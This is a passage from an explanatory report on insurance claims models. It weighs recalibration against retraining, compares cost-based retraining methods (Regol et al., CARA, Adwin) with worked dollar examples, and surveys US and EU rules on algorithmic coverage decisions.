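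The premise that recalibration is not enough is the hardest to defend. A recalibration map, which converts each score to a corrected one, can remove the average error at every score, so over-confidence alone never justifies retraining. But the map can't separate claims that share a score. Retraining is justified only if the corrected scores are still wrong for identifiable groups of claims and a better model could tell those groups apart. To look for such errors, the insurer can fit the map on half of its audited claims, then compare stated and observed rates in the other half by type of claim, policy edition and ground for denial.

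The calibration slope is a poor substitute for that test because a worsening slope can have different causes. *Learning from drops* explains that the predictions may simply be too extreme, which a recalibration map can correct, or the relation between facts and outcomes may have changed, which may require retraining.

An insurer often has the fewest reliable outcomes when it most wants to retrain, because the claims that expose a fault are usually the newest. Its records are plentiful, but in them a wrong denial that nobody challenged counts as correct. Mello and colleagues add that training data may not reflect recent changes in coverage policy. Relabelling old files can help after a rule change, but not with a kind of damage the insurer has never seen. If the insurer has too few outcomes to retrain, it can add one or two inputs to the existing score, or refer the affected claims to reviewers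 until they have decided more of them.

The last premise requires a fair comparison. If a developer tests a new model against the old one without correcting the old scores, the new model gets credit for an improvement that a simple recalibration map could have made. The developer should instead compare the new model with the old model plus a newly fitted recalibration map, and test both on audited claims that were not used to fit either one.

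For part of this test, the insurer can run both versions on every recent claim without knowing any outcomes, then send reviewers only the claims on which the recommendations differ. If the retrained model is right on 60% of those, about 150 reviews will usually be enough to show that it is better (with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate). If the two versions disagree on one claim in ten, retraining then raises accuracy by only two percentage points. For every three claims the new model corrects, it gets two wrong that the old model had right, and the insurer should find out who those two groups of claimants are before it switches. It also needs a random sample of claims to check the new model's calibration, since the disagreements are not typical claims.

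### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of errors

Whether an improvement is large enough to justify retraining depends on what retraining costs and how long the improvement will last. The cost approach compares the cost of retraining now with the expected cost of the extra errors the existing model would make before the next retraining decision.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine both costs into one total over *T* periods:

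Total cost = *eN* × (*α* × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in the *T* periods)

Here *e* is the cost of one mistake, *N* is the number of decisions in each period, and *α* is the price of one retraining divided by *eN*. They prove that the cheapest schedule includes at most *T* − √(*α* / *L*) retrainings, where *L* is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. If that limit is below 1, retraining can't pay for itself.

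Suppose an insurer decides 2,000 claims a month, a mistake costs $1,000 and retraining costs $500,000, so *α* is 0.25. If the error rates of models trained a month apart would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, the limit over 12 months is 12 − √250, which is negative, and the insurer shouldn't retrain. This reasoning suits gradual drift. A model trained just after a court ruling could be far more accurate than one trained just before it, and *L* would be so large that the limit would rule out almost nothing.

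Regol and colleagues decide whether to retrain by forecasting error rates. They fit a simple regression to the past performance of models of different ages, which gives a range of likely error rates for both the current model and models not yet trained. They then estimate a total cost for retraining and for keeping the current model, each set high enough that the actual cost should exceed it only 5% of the time. They retrain if retraining has the lower estimate.

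Their tests covered electricity prices, flight delays, Yelp reviews, critics' reviews of games, wildlife photographs and two artificial datasets. They compared methods at retraining costs from zero to the point where retraining would never be worthwhile. Their method had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets, although the paper's abstract claims a consistent advantage on all of them. Its cost was 18% lower than the next-best method's on the photographs, 8% lower on one artificial dataset and 5% lower on electricity prices, but less than 1% lower on the other three of those six.

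On flight delays, an earlier method called CARA did slightly better. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced CARA, which estimates a staleness cost, the extra mistakes that come from keeping an old model. The estimate gives more weight to errors on recent labelled cases that resemble the cases now awaiting a decision. For an insurer, errors on a type of claim that rarely comes in would add little. CARA retrains the model when the staleness cost passes a threshold, and it picks the threshold that gives the lowest cost on past data.

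The table compares this version of CARA with retraining at every alarm from Adwin, the drift detector used in the surgical study. Extra cost is the percentage by which a method's cost exceeds that of the cheapest schedule possible with hindsight, averaged over different retraining prices.

| Data | Extra cost, CARA | Extra cost, Adwin | Retrainings, CARA | Retrainings, Adwin | Accuracy, CARA | Accuracy, Adwin |
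|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 286% | 2.4 | 20 | 68% | 72% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 86% | 28 | 24 | 60% | 62% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 74% | 17 | 43 | 66% | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, CARA is more accurate with fewer retrainings, but on average it was less accurate than Adwin on all three real datasets, and it retrained more often on the flight-delay data. Its costs were lower because it accounted for the cost of retraining. The comparison also favours CARA because the costs in the table are calculated with the same staleness estimate that CARA minimizes. A simpler rule, retraining whenever the estimated staleness cost exceeded the cost of retraining, did nearly as well, with extra costs of 11%, 9% and 26%.

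Both papers count mistakes and don't measure calibration. Their experiments weight every mistake equally, use no insurance claims and don't include recalibration as an option. An insurer can make the same kind of comparison, but it has to use its own costs and include recalibration, which is cheaper than retraining.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 home insurance claims like those in the earlier storm example arrive every month, all scored at 0.95, and 60 of them are payable. The claims fall into a group of 200, of which 90% are non-payable, and a group of 100, of which 60% are non-payable. This time the cause of loss alone can't separate the two groups, but a model retrained as a trial can separate them by combining a dozen fields.

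Suppose a wrong payment costs $1,000 and a wrong denial costs $6,000. The old model denies all 300 claims, and its mistakes cost $360,000 a month. With a recalibration map, it pays all 300, and mistakes cost $240,000. The retrained model denies 200 of them and pays the other 100, which reduces the cost of mistakes to $180,000.

Recalibration costs $50,000 and takes one month. Retraining costs $500,000 and takes six. The insurer will next reconsider the model in 18 months.

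| Plan | Cost of mistakes | Cost of repair | Total over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $6.48 million | $0 | $6.48 million |
| Recalibrate | $4.44 million | $0.05 million | $4.49 million |
| Retrain, with no correction until then | $4.32 million | $0.50 million | $4.82 million |
| Recalibrate, then retrain | $3.72 million | $0.55 million | $4.27 million |

Compared with leaving the model unchanged, recalibration alone saves $1.99 million and retraining alone saves $1.66 million. Doing both saves only $220,000 more than recalibration alone. The retrained model saves $60,000 a month more than the recalibration map, so it must be used for more than eight months to repay its cost. If the insurer planned to replace the model after a year, the retrained version would be in use for only six months, and retraining would lose $140,000.

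Even the $220,000 is uncertain. The whole gain comes from the 200 claims that the insurer would still deny. If the estimate that 90% of them are not payable is based on 200 audited claims, its 95% interval runs from 85% to 93%. The monthly result could then range from a loss of about $9,000 to a gain of about $108,000. A cautious insurer would audit more of these claims before committing $500,000.

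### Four simpler policies

An operator might prefer a standing policy to a new calculation each time. Good arguments support each of four policies, although the policies conflict.

Retraining on a schedule doesn't depend on alarms, which need outcomes that may arrive months late. If the labels are up to date, it also picks up changes that don't show in the files or scores. Developers, reviewers and regulators know the date and can prepare for it. A schedule can also be efficient. On flight-delay data, a version of CARA that retrained at a fixed interval, chosen from past data, had 5.5% extra cost, compared with 6.1% for the threshold version. But a schedule may replace a sound model for no reason, and if the labels come from the insurer's own denials, each round of retraining can make the over-confidence worse.

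An insurer might retrain at every alarm because delay hurts claimants, most of whom never appeal. This policy works well when retraining is cheap. Regol and colleagues found that, at low retraining prices, most versions of the alarm methods came close to the best possible cost on the electricity data. At a high price, the best schedule in hindsight had no retraining, and the stricter version of Adwin, which retrained once on average, cost 22% more. The price would probably stay high for a claims model because retraining requires audited labels, testing and approval. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so the insurer could spend months retraining a model when its reviewers were at fault.

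*Learning from drops* supports recalibrating first, since it recommends the least complex update that meets the need. An insurer can also remove a bad recalibration map immediately. But recalibration can hide a fault. After the court ruling in the earlier example, a new map makes the calibration curve look right and stops the alarms, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the insurer still denies the 100 claims that the ruling made valid. Anyone who recalibrates first therefore needs to check the affected groups afterwards and set a date for deciding whether to retrain.

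The remaining policy is to withdraw the model from the affected claims. Mello and colleagues argue that AI may not be suitable for some reviews, especially complex ones, until the technology improves, and that insurers should apply the closest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly indicate that a request can't be approved. Withdrawal takes effect immediately and needs no new labels, but it requires examiners, who make mistakes and take time.

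In the worked example, suppose examiners decide the 300 claims without a recommendation from the model, and correctly decide 90% of both the payable and the non-payable ones. Each referral costs $500, including the harm to the claimant from delay. Referring all the claims costs $210,000 a month, which is less than using the map but more than using the retrained model. Compared with permanent referral, the retrained model would take nearly 17 months to repay its cost. An insurer with enough good examiners might reasonably keep referring these claims and never retrain for them, but one with few could refer them only for a while.

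### Protecting claimants before the repair is ready

Choosing between these policies is easier if the insurer sets separate triggers for protecting claimants and for retraining. On the day of an alarm, it can stop automatic denials, refer the affected claims and hide the confidence figure, but retraining the model takes months.

Referral needs less evidence than retraining because the insurer can easily reverse it. In the worked example, referral saves $150,000 in a month if the scores really are too high. If the alarm is false and 95% of the claims are not payable, referral costs about $98,000 more than denying them all. Referral is therefore cheaper when the alarm has more than a 39% chance of being real. Retraining after a false alarm would waste $500,000 and might replace a sound model with a worse one.

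The sequential test described earlier can supply two alarm levels. The insurer could start referrals when *M* reaches 5, which allows a 20% chance of a false alarm over the model's life, and start testing the case for retraining when *M* reaches 20. If accuracy has been 90% instead of 95% from the start, referrals would begin after about 90 audited denials on average, compared with about 160 if they also waited for *M* to reach 20. Reaching 20 is evidence only that the over-confidence is real, and doesn't establish any of the other premises.

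Each referral trigger also needs a condition for ending the referrals, such as the repaired model passing a test on recent audited claims of the affected kind. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to clear a backlog could switch automatic denials back on too soon.

Changing the model does not help people whose claims the insurer has already denied. In the worked example, a fault that went unnoticed for four months would have produced 240 wrong denials. The insurer should reopen those claims when it confirms the fault, without waiting for claimants to appeal. Reopening them also provides some of the reliable outcomes needed to retrain the model.

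### Three cases

Suppose first that a model is equally over-confident in every group the insurer checks, with log-odds twice what they should be, like model B's. Recalibration corrects the scores and leaves none of these groups with a systematic error, so the over-confidence doesn't justify retraining. If long training caused it, retraining the same kind of model in the same way would probably bring it back. The insurer should apply a recalibration map, reopen recent denials that the corrected scores wouldn't support, and change the training method when it next builds a model.

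After a hurricane, an insurer knows that its mix of claims has changed, so it can refer storm claims without waiting for an alarm. It should then audit a random sample of them. If storm claims are still as likely to be payable as before, and the old audits include enough of them, the insurer can reweight the old audits and fit a new map.

If retraining takes six months and the insurer decides most of this hurricane's claims sooner, retraining will mainly help in the next hurricane. If a retrained model would save $400,000 per hurricane and one arrives every four years on average, the expected saving is $100,000 a year. A special retraining that costs $500,000 would therefore take five years to pay for itself. Adding the audited storm claims to the next planned retraining would be much cheaper.

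A changed exclusion clause is the strongest reason to retrain the model. A fixed rule can refer the affected claims for review from the day of the change, but recalibration can't correct their scores separately from those of other claims. To retrain, the insurer can relabel old files using the current wording if the files record the relevant facts. If the new clause depends on how long a house had been empty, for example, and nobody used to ask, the insurer has to collect that information first.

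Even then, full retraining may be unnecessary. Adding a single flag to the old score may be enough, and any affected claims that a fixed rule can settle don't need a score. The case for retraining is stronger when the new wording interacts with many facts, as a new definition of storm damage might. An insurer that uses a vendor's model may be unable to retrain it, so Mello and colleagues recommend working with vendors to make sure models are updated when coverage policies change.

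### What current rules require

There is no numerical limit on calibration error in the federal guidance on algorithms in Medicare Advantage, the NAIC's model bulletin, Mondaq's summary of state laws or the EU's AI Act. These rules mostly cover how organizations make and supervise decisions, and they let organizations choose their own measurements.

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) lets Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but holds the insurers responsible for following the rules. An insurer can't end care after a hospital stay based only on a predicted length of stay, and must first reassess the patient. It also can't refuse an inpatient admission based on an algorithm alone. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 therefore wouldn't be enough to justify either decision.

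CMS also says that insurers can't use AI to shift coverage criteria over time, because the published criteria are fixed. This matters for retraining because a model that learned a stricter pattern from recent denials could in effect apply criteria the insurer never published. Mello and colleagues point out that federal rules don't require insurers to have a process to ensure they meet the standards.

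The NAIC (2023) adopted a model bulletin as a template for state regulators. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Wisconsin OCI's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) is that state's version. Under the bulletin, insurers' decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools they use. Regulators expect each insurer to have a written program that covers the monitoring, updating and retirement of its AI systems, with stricter controls where consumers could suffer more harm.

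The program should also cover model drift and retesting as necessary. The NAIC suggests comparing a model's performance before and after launch, or measuring it against expert review, which is similar to an audit sample. The bulletin doesn't prescribe specific practices, but regulators can ask for the thresholds an insurer adopted. If the insurer has documented a trigger for referral or retraining, an examiner can check whether the insurer acted when the trigger was met.

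The NAIC has also been developing optional questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states began piloting in March 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the new draft directs examiners to consider whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision and whether they ever do. The working group planned to present the draft for adoption in mid-November 2026. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026), a presentation to regulators at an earlier meeting listed five factors for judging a system's risk, including how quickly the system can change through drift or vendor updates.

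State laws on health insurance focus on human review. Mondaq reports that Arizona requires medical directors to exercise independent judgement, and that Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care solely because of an AI's determination. Indiana prohibits automated downcoding, which reduces a claim to a cheaper billing code, unless a person reviews the medical record. As Mondaq describes them, these laws don't require insurers to measure how many of the model's errors human reviewers catch.

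The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes in its list of high-risk uses systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and systems for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. It doesn't specifically list private insurers' decisions on claims. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, monitor the systems in use, and correct, disable or withdraw any that break the Act's requirements. An organization that uses such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the two triggers, the Act thus treats stopping a system separately from repairing it.

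These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, including benefit decisions, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.
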